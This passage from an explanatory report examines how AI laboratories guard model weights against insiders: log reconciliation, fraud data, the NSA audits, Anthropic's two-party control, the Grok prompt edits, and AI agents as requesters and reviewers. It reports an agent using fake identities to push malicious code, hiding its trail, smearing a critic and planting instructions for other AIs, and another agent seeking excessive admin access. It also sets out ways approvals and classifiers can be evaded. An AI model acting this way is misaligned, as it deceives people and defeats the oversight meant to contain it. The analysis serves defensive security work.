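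Suppose the laboratory stores its one-terabyte model as 25 files of 40 gigabytes each. An engineer asks to copy one file to a test machine, and a colleague approves. The access system should open only that file, but because of a faulty setting it opens all 25. That evening, the laboratory has three records of what happened:

| Record | Kept by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The approval system | One file, 40 gigabytes, between 2 pm and 6 pm |
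| Storage log | The engineer's own team | 40 gigabytes read at 2.05 pm |
| Network traffic | The network team | 40 gigabytes sent at 2.05 pm, then 960 gigabytes between 3 pm and 5.40 pm |

The first two records agree, but the engineer's team can edit the second. The network team's figures add up to 1,000 gigabytes, which is the whole model and 25 times what the colleague approved. Nothing else looks unusual, because the engineer had a valid approval and finished within the permitted hours.

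The reviewer has to start from the traffic and look for an approval that covers each movement of data. This would reveal the 960 gigabytes that nobody approved, and would also find any copy that the engineer made without asking anyone. A reviewer who started from the approvals and checked that each file arrived would pass this transfer, because the approved file did arrive.

Records of approved transfers and network traffic seldom match exactly, because the traffic includes addresses and repeated data as well as the file. If the laboratory ignores differences of up to 10%, an engineer could take an extra four gigabytes with every approved 40-gigabyte file and collect the missing 960 gigabytes in 240 transfers. Comparing totals over several months would help detect this. If one engineer's traffic is always 10% above the approved amount while other engineers' traffic is 3% above, the laboratory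 should find out why.

Banks have had the records for this kind of comparison and failed to use them. At Punjab National Bank, the guarantees went out over SWIFT but were missing from the bank's ledger, so comparing the SWIFT messages with the ledger should have exposed them, no matter whose passwords the branch had used. At Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel's last false trades were discovered partly because another department had kept its own copy of the data.

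A nightly comparison would detect the 960-gigabyte transfer several hours after the data had left. The laboratory could instead compare the records every minute and cut the connection when traffic exceeded the approved amount by more than 10%, which would stop the engineer soon after 44 gigabytes. The comparison would then act as a data limit and would need the same protection against anyone who wanted to relax it.

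### How organisations find fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15%, reviews by managers 13% and account reconciliation 5%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data exposed only 3%, although 49% of the employers had some kind of proactive data monitoring.

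Those low shares may understate how well reconciliation and monitoring work, since both could stop some frauds so early that nobody calls in an investigator. They also exposed frauds sooner than tips did, after a median of eight months for reconciliation and seven for automated monitoring, compared with 12 for tips.

More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. An AI laboratory would probably get less help from outside, because customers notice missing money, but stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place. It would depend mainly on its own staff, who need somebody safe to tell. Among people who reported a fraud to a person instead of through a formal channel, 32% went to their direct supervisor, who in a small team may be the requester or the requester's friend.

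ACFE's figures are weak evidence for its claim that training staff to recognise fraud produces more tips. Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71% worked for organisations that provided such training, but 67% of all the victim organisations provided it. Most tips would therefore have come from trained employees even if the training had made no difference.

The median fraud lasted 12 months, whether one person, two people or a larger group committed it. Losses were much larger when more people took part:

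| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $27,000 |

The medians show no sign that colluding employees stay hidden for longer, even though they can approve each other's actions. They took money faster. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get round controls. Perhaps larger thefts also need more people, or groups steal more because each member wants a share. Two people splitting $125,000 get $62,500 each, not much more than the typical lone thief. These figures describe willing accomplices, so an approver whom the thief deceived would not count as a second perpetrator.

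A survey like this can't include undiscovered frauds, which probably makes the typical duration look too short. ACFE also asked each member for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which probably makes the duration look too long, because losses grow with time. It accepted only finished cases with a reasonably certain culprit. The 12-month figure is therefore a rough guide to how long solved frauds lasted, but it doesn't reliably show how long a careful insider could stay hidden.

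### Two weeks away from the desk

Many frauds need daily attention, as Kerviel's did when colleagues kept asking about his trades, so US bank supervisors use required absences against dishonest employees. In December 1996, after illegal activities had caused large trading losses, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* asked banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks.

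Someone else must do the absent employee's daily work, and the absence must last until all pending transactions have cleared. The Federal Reserve also tells banks to cut off the employee's remote access and to bar colleagues from carrying out the employee's instructions. Without that last rule, an employee could keep a fraud going by telephoning a helpful colleague. A bank that makes an exception must document it and tell its internal auditors.

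A second US regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends two uninterrupted weeks of vacation. Its manual, quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, explains that an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate records and answer questions.

In the ACFE survey, victim organisations that required leave or rotated jobs had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that did neither, and found the fraud after eight months instead of 12. Only 27% of the victims had such a policy, and they may well have had better controls of other kinds, which could explain part of the difference. ACFE also lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs associated with the largest losses and the longest frauds.

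At an AI laboratory, required leave would be most useful against abuse that lasts months. If an engineer relies on one obliging approver, whoever covers that approver's leave will see the requests for the first time and may question them. If an account stays active while its owner is away, somebody else must have the credential. Leave would not stop an engineer who copies the model in one afternoon and needs no further access.

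### What auditors found at the NSA

Logs and approvals also need an outside check on whether they work as their owners believe. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave the National Security Agency good reason to make sure that its own did. It started 40 reforms called "Secure-the-Net", and by June 2015 it had told the congressional intelligence committees that 34 were complete.

The Defense Department's inspector general, an official watchdog, then examined seven reforms that dealt with administrators and other users with special privileges. The findings are in the DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016):

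| Reform | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration, with levels of access | Effective |
| Count of system administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial |
| Two-stage sign-in for system administrators | Partial |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people with authority to move data on removable media | Not effective |

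The auditors visited four sites to test the two-person rule and found that staff followed consistent processes for authorising entry. At three of the sites, however, they saw unlocked server racks inside the rooms, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Anyone who had properly entered with a colleague could therefore open equipment unrelated to their work, and the only safeguard was the colleague's attention.

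The gap in monitoring was at least as serious, because administrators can do more than ordinary users and can often hide what they do better. Without a complete record of their activity, the agency could know who had received access but not how they had used it. Censors removed most of the details from the public version, so outsiders can't tell which activities the agency wasn't monitoring.

The National Security Agency could not show that it had reduced its number of privileged users. According to the DoD Inspector General, the agency did not know how many it had before the reforms, and officials had relied on a spreadsheet they no longer had. They removed some users' privileges and made them reapply, after which the number of privileged users rose steadily. The list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. For this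 group, officials compared the number who reapplied in early 2014 with an earlier estimate they could not support, and counted the difference as a reduction. The number of people in the group rose over the following year.

The auditors blamed the lack of a detailed plan. A senior official repeatedly told them that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks. The agency replied that it had needed to act quickly and that nobody could remove the insider threat entirely. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the agency should have planned how to measure its progress. It had reported some reforms as complete when they were only partly finished.

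The two-person rule remained a problem for years. In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access at its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls* describes the same criticism in the inspector general's report for October 2018 to March 2019. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, describes a later report that still included it, more than eight years after Snowden's disclosures.

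The later reports may be repeating one unresolved recommendation rather than describing separate failures, since the 2018 report listed the weakness among outstanding recommendations. The press accounts also don't give the number of rooms affected. Even so, an agency with unusually strong reasons to enforce a two-person rule, and plenty of money to do it, had not satisfied its own auditors by then.

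### When the reviewer believes the story

A reviewer who finds 960 unexplained gigabytes will ask the engineer about them, and a persuasive engineer will have an answer. The reviewer must then judge the engineer's explanation, much as the approver did, but the engineer has had longer to prepare and the question sounds more like an accusation. Most of the staff who questioned Kerviel accepted his answers.

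Before speaking to the engineer, the reviewer should collect the network team's figures and ask the destination's owner what arrived. The laboratory can also require evidence from someone other than the engineer before anyone marks a discrepancy as resolved. If the reviewer reports to the engineer's manager, a different manager should see the unresolved cases.

Random audits catch less misuse when an insider can persuade the reviewers. Suppose reviewers check one approval in ten, chosen at random, and recognise any misuse they see. An engineer who misuses one approval has a 10% chance of being caught, and one who misuses 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the engineer can persuade half of the reviewers that the misuse is acceptable, these chances fall to 5% and 64%.

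Random reviews can deter an engineer who would need to break the rules repeatedly, provided the engineer knows that somebody reads the log. They offer little protection against a single theft. A laboratory that copies its weights to new destinations only 50 times a year can review every copy, which raises the chance of catching a single theft to 100%, or to 50% if the engineer can persuade half of the reviewers.

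By then the engineer has the files. Of the organisations in ACFE's survey, 56% recovered none of what they lost and only 15% recovered all of it. A laboratory would be worse off, because even if the police seized the engineer's copy of the model, nobody could be sure it was the only one.

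## What AI laboratories do, and what changes when AI agents ask or approve

Since a laboratory can't be sure of recovering a stolen model, most of the protection has to come before an engineer gets access to the weights. Anthropic has publicly described this stage several times since 2023, so outsiders can compare its plans with what it later said it had built.

### Anthropic's two-party control

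Anthropic calls two-person approval "two-party control". Its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models needed this control. Under it, nobody has permanent access to the critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic said that it was still putting the control in place, and that even new laboratories without large budgets could adopt it.

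By October 2024 Anthropic had a more detailed plan, which it described as non-binding. Engineers would confirm each request with a hardware device, and each grant of access would include only the permissions the work needed. The plan also included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, so approvers would have fewer requests to judge.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working system of two-party approval for access to model weights. The company published the paper when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second party has to authorise the request at the time, and the permission expires automatically.

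Anthropic expects two-person approval to make it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account will reach the weights, and the control does that well. Its resistance to a persuasive colleague depends on details that Anthropic hasn't described, such as who picks the approver and whether the engineer can ask somebody else after a refusal. A company has good reason to keep parts of its security private, but a thief would gain little from learning that software assigns the approvers at random.

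The same safeguards include limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic called preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It hopes eventually to make the limits so tight that somebody would notice a theft before the copy finished, the same race as in the earlier calculation. The work had already helped the company learn how data was leaving its systems, which it needed to know before it could restrict the flow.

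Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some exceptions existed in May 2025. The company didn't say how many there were or whether any affected the weights. Nearly every organisation has such exceptions, and a dishonest engineer who knows of one doesn't need to persuade an approver.

Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits. Certification mostly establishes that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but it doesn't measure how often an approver turns down a false but plausible request. The October 2024 plan included simulated insider attacks by outside testers. Results from even one such test on approvers would be better evidence of how often they refuse these requests than a certificate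 is.

### An engineer outside the standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most people who might try to steal its model weights, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote classified insiders by their access to systems that process the weights. Basic insiders have neither permanent nor time-limited access, while sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request time-limited access. The company promised strong controls against basic insiders, but the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or those working for a state.

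The term "sophisticated" is misleading here because its definition depends on access, not skill. Any engineer who can request access to the weights counts as sophisticated, however unskilled, and one who can't counts as basic. The engineer who requests four hours of access for a migration would therefore fall outside the standard.

Two-party control applies to engineers with access, because they can make requests. Anthropic had therefore built a control that might stop a dishonest engineer, but did not claim to be well protected against one. That is reasonable for a company that doubts its own defences, and more honest than claiming that a second approval solves the problem. The ASL-3 announcement is not a promise that two-party control will stop an authorised engineer who deceives a colleague.

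The standard still covered some attacks that rely on persuasion. An employee without authorised access to the weights might persuade a colleague who has it to fetch them, much as Edward Snowden relied on a colleague's certificate. That employee is a basic insider under Anthropic's definition, even though the plan depends on someone else's access.

Anthropic adopted this wording shortly before it announced the safeguards, in a 14 May 2025 amendment to the footnote that it called a minor revision. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group.

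The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements about a week before announcing that it had met them. He pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees could get access to "systems that process model weights", and guessed that it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could resist organised criminals if it couldn't resist its own engineers, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

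That last argument is only partly right, because a call-back can expose a criminal using a stolen account but not a dishonest engineer using their own. If approvers actually make the call, a laboratory can therefore be better protected against stolen accounts than against dishonest engineers.

Greenblatt's argument about the range of models involved was stronger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the same security standard would apply to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Such a model would be worth far more to a rival than one that only raised the risk of amateur weapons-making, and a rival has more money to tempt an insider. Greenblatt acknowledged that other companies' security commitments were worse.

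In a later argument on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, pointed out that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He thought that a team at one of those companies, with an executive's support, could access the machines and extract Claude's weights, which would put Anthropic in breach of its promise to withstand corporate spies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions.

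A second Anthropic employee in the discussion thought that people at partner companies could count as insiders. Habryka replied that this reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that partners had thousands of people with authorised access. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean somebody authorised to access the weights themselves, he said, and he wasn't sure why the policy referred to the systems instead. If somebody who helps shape the policy reads it differently from its literal wording, outsiders can't tell how many people the exclusion covers.

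Another participant argued that Habryka had confused physical access to a machine with the ability to read its data. Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. Habryka still thought that a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware would get the data. Two-party control is largely irrelevant to this dispute, because a technician at a cloud company who takes a machine apart never submits a request.

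### Insiders up to the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic can't commit to the recommendations on its own.

In its strongest recommendation about insiders, Anthropic argues that a laboratory should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Meeting it would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict the most privileged engineers and everyone else, "up to and including the company's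 CEO".

Including the chief executive makes sense because an approver may assume a chief executive is entitled to the company's model, just as Hofling's nurses trusted a doctor's order. An exemption for executives would also give impostors an obvious person to imitate.

Anthropic's plan for that stage relies more on watching people than on stopping them. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It calls this "eyes on everything". The system could detect a pattern that no single approver would see, such as an engineer who asks for slightly more than each job needs. It would probably detect a single quick theft too late, unless an alert could also cut off the transfer.

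In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the new policy's attention to insiders but summed the policy up as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That description fits the measures on insiders, since the restrictions on senior staff are a recommendation and the monitoring is a goal. Anthropic might object that it has made some firm promises, such as publishing regular risk reports.

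The policy also includes a two-person rule at the top of the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, both review and approve each risk report and decide whether development can continue. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for continuing depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with its competitors'. Mowshowitz would require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities. He has a point, since two executives who work together every day and want the same launch are poorly placed to check each other.

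Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously and choose which recipient gets the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anonymous reporting may do more against a senior insider than another approval would, because tips expose more workplace fraud than any other method.

A case from spring 2026 fits that pattern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used Anthropic's models, including one of the most capable, for work they weren't assigned. The route stayed open for several weeks until somebody outside the company reported it to Anthropic in April. Anthropic's own monitoring doesn't seem to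 have detected the problem first. The company contained it within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any model weights.

Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for "eyes on everything". A broader effort to harden its systems is due by 1 July 2027 and now covers the physical security of data centres, because the company is building more of its own. These dates may change, as they did in May 2026, when Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security from May to September so that staff could work on the broader effort first. It later reported that it had built a prototype of its main systems under such security, but had spent most of the time measuring how much this reduced productivity and had not focused on physical controls.

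Anthropic's statements carry different weight depending on whether they are promises, descriptions of current practice or findings that somebody outside the company has checked:

| Control | What Anthropic has undertaken | What it says it has done | Outside checks it has described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's consent for access to weights | To keep its security at least as strong as in May 2025 | In use by May 2025 | Audits of an early design |
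| Limits on outgoing data | The same | Preliminary version in use by May 2025 | Audits of an early design |
| AI analysis of insiders' activity | A goal for January 2027, which may change | Still working towards it in October 2026 | Future risk reports, in some circumstances |
| Restrictions on the chief executive | A recommendation for the industry | No specific control described | None |

The last column is the weakest. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts with no financial interest in the company to review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. A different outsider checks the company's compliance with its procedures about once a year, but not the results. That reviewer could find that Anthropic published every report on time even if nobody had tested whether a colleague can talk an approver into granting access.

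### What other laboratories disclose

OpenAI described a similar control in June 2024. More than one party had to approve access to the research storage that held its model weights, and permission for sensitive resources expired after a set time. The company also restricted where data could go from its research systems. It used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to employees who were about to request broad ones. This is a modest and sensible use of AI, since the approver receives a smaller request and the model leaves every approval to people.

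The other large developers have published less about who approves what. Google DeepMind's safety framework matches the level of security to a model's capabilities, and Google has used multi-party authorization elsewhere in the company for years. Under Meta's 2025 framework, only a small group of staff would have access to a model that Meta judged too dangerous to release. For the Llama models, whose weights Meta has published, the approval that mattered was the decision to release them. The aim stated in xAI's 2025 risk framework, to prevent theft by motivated attackers without state backing, does not describe a specific control.

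A company may have good controls that it doesn't describe. Anthropic leaves details out of its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and others presumably do the same. The comparison therefore shows what outsiders can hold each company to, but it is a poor guide to which company a dishonest engineer could most easily steal from.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on securing model weights, and several of these companies measure themselves against it. The report defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory could probably stop. The first covers amateurs, and the second professionals looking for an easy target. The third adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two add the intelligence services of powerful states. RAND's advice includes keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the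 weights and running an insider-threat programme.

RAND's scale calls for protection against insiders at a lower level than protection against states. In 2025, Anthropic did not count anyone who could request access among the threats its security had to stop, which looks hard to reconcile with the third level, since that level includes insiders. Its 2026 recommendations point to roughly the fourth level for the most capable models, and a laboratory could hardly reach that without protecting against its own engineers.

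In 2026 RAND turned to algorithmic secrets, the methods a laboratory uses to train its models. These are harder to protect with a second person's approval, because an engineer needs to know the methods to do the job and may be able to remember an important one or write it down in a few pages. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for days would not stop a short document. A laboratory therefore has to rely more on dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole method, which makes it harder to find an approver who understands the request.

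Regulators have so far left the details of approval largely to the companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its security measures include limiting and regularly auditing access to unreleased weights, and checking the backgrounds of people who could obtain that access. Each company writes its own framework. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which it warns may not fully follow the code. Background checks may keep some dishonest people out, but they don't help an approver deal with those who get through.

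In the United States, minimum standards for laboratories' internal controls are due in January 2027. If they require only a second authorised person, they will leave the same gap as NIST's definition of dual authorization. The standards would be more useful if they required a source of facts that the requester doesn't control, and required auditors to submit false requests and count how many are approved.

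### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Someone may be able to change how a model behaves by editing its instructions, without access to its weights. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI reversed the change.

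Early on 14 May 2025, three months after the previous incident, somebody changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's existing review process.

The public accounts don't explain how the employee's change got past review at xAI. If the employee could publish new instructions alone, xAI had a custom of asking a second person but no mechanism to enforce it. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, the mechanism existed but the review failed. Software that blocks publication without a second approval would fix the first fault but not the second.

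xAI promised additional checks to stop employees changing the instructions without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the instructions, so that anyone could read them and comment. Publication is an unusual remedy, and probably a good one for this kind of text. It gives thousands of strangers the chance to act as late reviewers, and they owe the employee no favours. It works only if the published text matches what the chatbot is actually using, so somebody other than the author has to compare the two.

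Review can miss problems even when nobody avoids it. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours after an update that xAI did not describe as unauthorised. A reviewer who understands every word of a plain-English instruction may still not foresee how a model will respond to it. The reviewer needs to see the model's answers before and after the change, preferably to questions that the author of the change didn't choose.

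### When an AI agent makes the request

Laboratories now give AI agents much of the work for which engineers used to request access. An agent can ask for more access than it needs without any bad intent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which somebody asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and an automatic check blocked it because it went far beyond the task.

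An agent may also try to deceive the approver. The clearest known case is in *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July, AISI was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge when one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project unconnected with the institute. Maintainers of such projects decide whether to accept changes that strangers propose, so they are in much the same position as an approver.

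The agent created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. One posed as a separate person who endorsed the change, according to the institute's technical findings as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent used a second account to try to discredit him. Demir had no part in the approval and had evidence that didn't come from the requester. The outside firm had the same two advantages when a colleague phoned it about Jérôme Kerviel's trades.

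The institute ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The investigation found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In some runs, a faulty task description had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and it isn't clear how far they understood that the people were real.

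These conditions make the case a poor guide to how often agents will behave this way in ordinary work. However, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and some agents misbehaved even when they had the information to solve the task properly. AISI judged that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on alert people, not on a technical barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged the incident at the end of August and said the company was analysing it in depth.

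Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists concluded approval shouldn't depend on a single person's judgement. A second reviewer would help, but only if that reviewer is a real and separate person. Approval software counts accounts, so an agent that can create accounts can supply its own approvals. A laboratory already knows who its employees are, so it can require each approval to come from a named person's security key and bar agents from creating or holding any account with approval rights.

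The maintainer was dealing with strangers, whereas an agent inside a laboratory belongs to the company and may have completed hundreds of honest tasks for the approver's own team. The approver therefore presumes that it is acting in good faith, as they would with a colleague. Refusing an agent should be less awkward than refusing a colleague, because the approver won't have to socialise with it afterwards. But a colleague is often waiting for the agent's work, and the approver may be just as reluctant to delay that person.

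A bigger difference is that a human insider who has been refused several times will start to worry about attracting attention, while an agent may try another way to finish its task. Suppose an approver accepts only 2% of false reasons. If an agent can submit 50 separate requests and nobody connects them, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the first refusal closes the matter, the chance stays at 2%. The system therefore has to link requests that serve the same task, even when they come from different agents. In the institute's tests, one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

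An audit log deters people because it can lead to dismissal or prison. An AI agent faces neither, so a log of its actions is useful mainly to the staff who have to stop it and find out what it did.

An agent can also influence the approver through an honest engineer. If it tells the engineer that a migration needs the model weights, and the engineer requests them in their own name, the approver sees a request from a trusted colleague who sincerely believes the claim but may not have checked it. The approval screen should therefore show when a request began with an agent, and the engineer should have to state which facts they confirmed from other sources.

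### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Agents also tire approvers by asking for permission so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer and, in manual mode, asks permission for individual actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

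For an experiment by Anthropic, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

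An automatic classifier, a separate AI that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

Here too, the gain from a second opinion is smaller than it would be if the testers and the classifier judged independently. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on those as on the rest. The testers and the classifier apparently found the same commands hard to recognise.

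Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so an engineer guarding a real system would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with what happened to the nurses whose second checks became a formality.

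Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Many of the plans may have been rejected over taste rather than safety, but the difference still suggests that people read a proposal more carefully when it covers a whole piece of work and doesn't arrive every few minutes. A laboratory would do better to ask an approver once about an agent's entire migration, with a fixed destination and amount of data, than to ask about each command.

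Users tired of permission requests also found ways to avoid them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a broad class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". Standing permission of this kind resembles a lent password, because the owner agrees once and has no say in how it is used afterwards.

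Human review becomes harder to staff as laboratories use more agents. If 1,000 agents each made 20 requests a day and a person spent one minute on each request, the work would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days on nothing else. Laboratories are unlikely to hire that many people, so either software will handle most of the requests or a few people will approve them with little scrutiny.

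### An AI system as the second reviewer

Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine changes to its code. In the May 2025 account, Anthropic said it did this especially for less sensitive files, and that it sped up second reviews of small updates to changes somebody had already approved. It also required additional reviews for some changes to code related to the weights and security. It is sensible to have the AI review minor updates and people review the sensitive files.

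The second approval under a two-person rule must come from an authorised person, so an AI review doesn't count. A laboratory could change the rule, so it is more useful to ask whether an AI reviewer does what the second person is there to do.

An AI reviewer is better than a human one in some respects. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment performed as well at the end of a long session as at the beginning. An AI reviewer can read every line of a change at any hour and look up the destination of every transfer, a step busy people tend to skip. It also has no friendship or launch bonus at stake. Many of the pressures that lead colleagues to agree to bad requests come from working together, and software doesn't face them in the same form.

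But an AI reviewer can also be deceived. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier with artificial attacks built to find its weaknesses, and then strengthened it, which reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. A 7% miss rate is good for software that handles thousands of routine actions, but it would be alarming if the classifier were the only safeguard against theft of the weights, particularly if the thief could keep trying.

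Hidden instructions in the material an AI reviewer reads can also manipulate it directly, which is the closest software equivalent of social engineering. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, made 720 such attempts across 72 situations against three Claude models running with the automatic check, and none succeeded. That is a strong result for those situations, but it can't rule out methods nobody has thought of yet. AISI also found that its misbehaving agent had tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

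Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If Claude both writes and reviews a change, author and reviewer may share blind spots, like two approvers trained by the same manager. Using a reviewer model from another developer would help, though it may have learned from much of the same material. The reviewer also needs its own information, because even a highly intelligent AI reviewer is making a primed check if it reads only the agent's explanation.

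The same difficulty affects the plan to have AI search a laboratory's logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, because some of those insiders will be AI systems. Anthropic recognises part of this problem in its 2026 policy, where it warns that AI may one day do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, and that people should then consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. This is a reason to have people check a random sample of the requests that the AI reviewer approved, using records that no agent can edit.

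An engineer who can edit the AI reviewer's instructions can influence every later approval without persuading anyone, as the changes to Grok's instructions suggest. The reviewer should therefore not approve access requests from the people who maintain it, and changing its instructions should require at least as much human approval as the most sensitive action it reviews.

Anthropic doesn't treat its classifier as a full replacement for human review. It designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. It also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For requests to copy the weights, a laboratory could use an AI reviewer to reject those that don't match the migration plan and send the remaining few to two people. Those people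 would have fewer requests to read, but they would still have to decide each one as if nobody had checked it.
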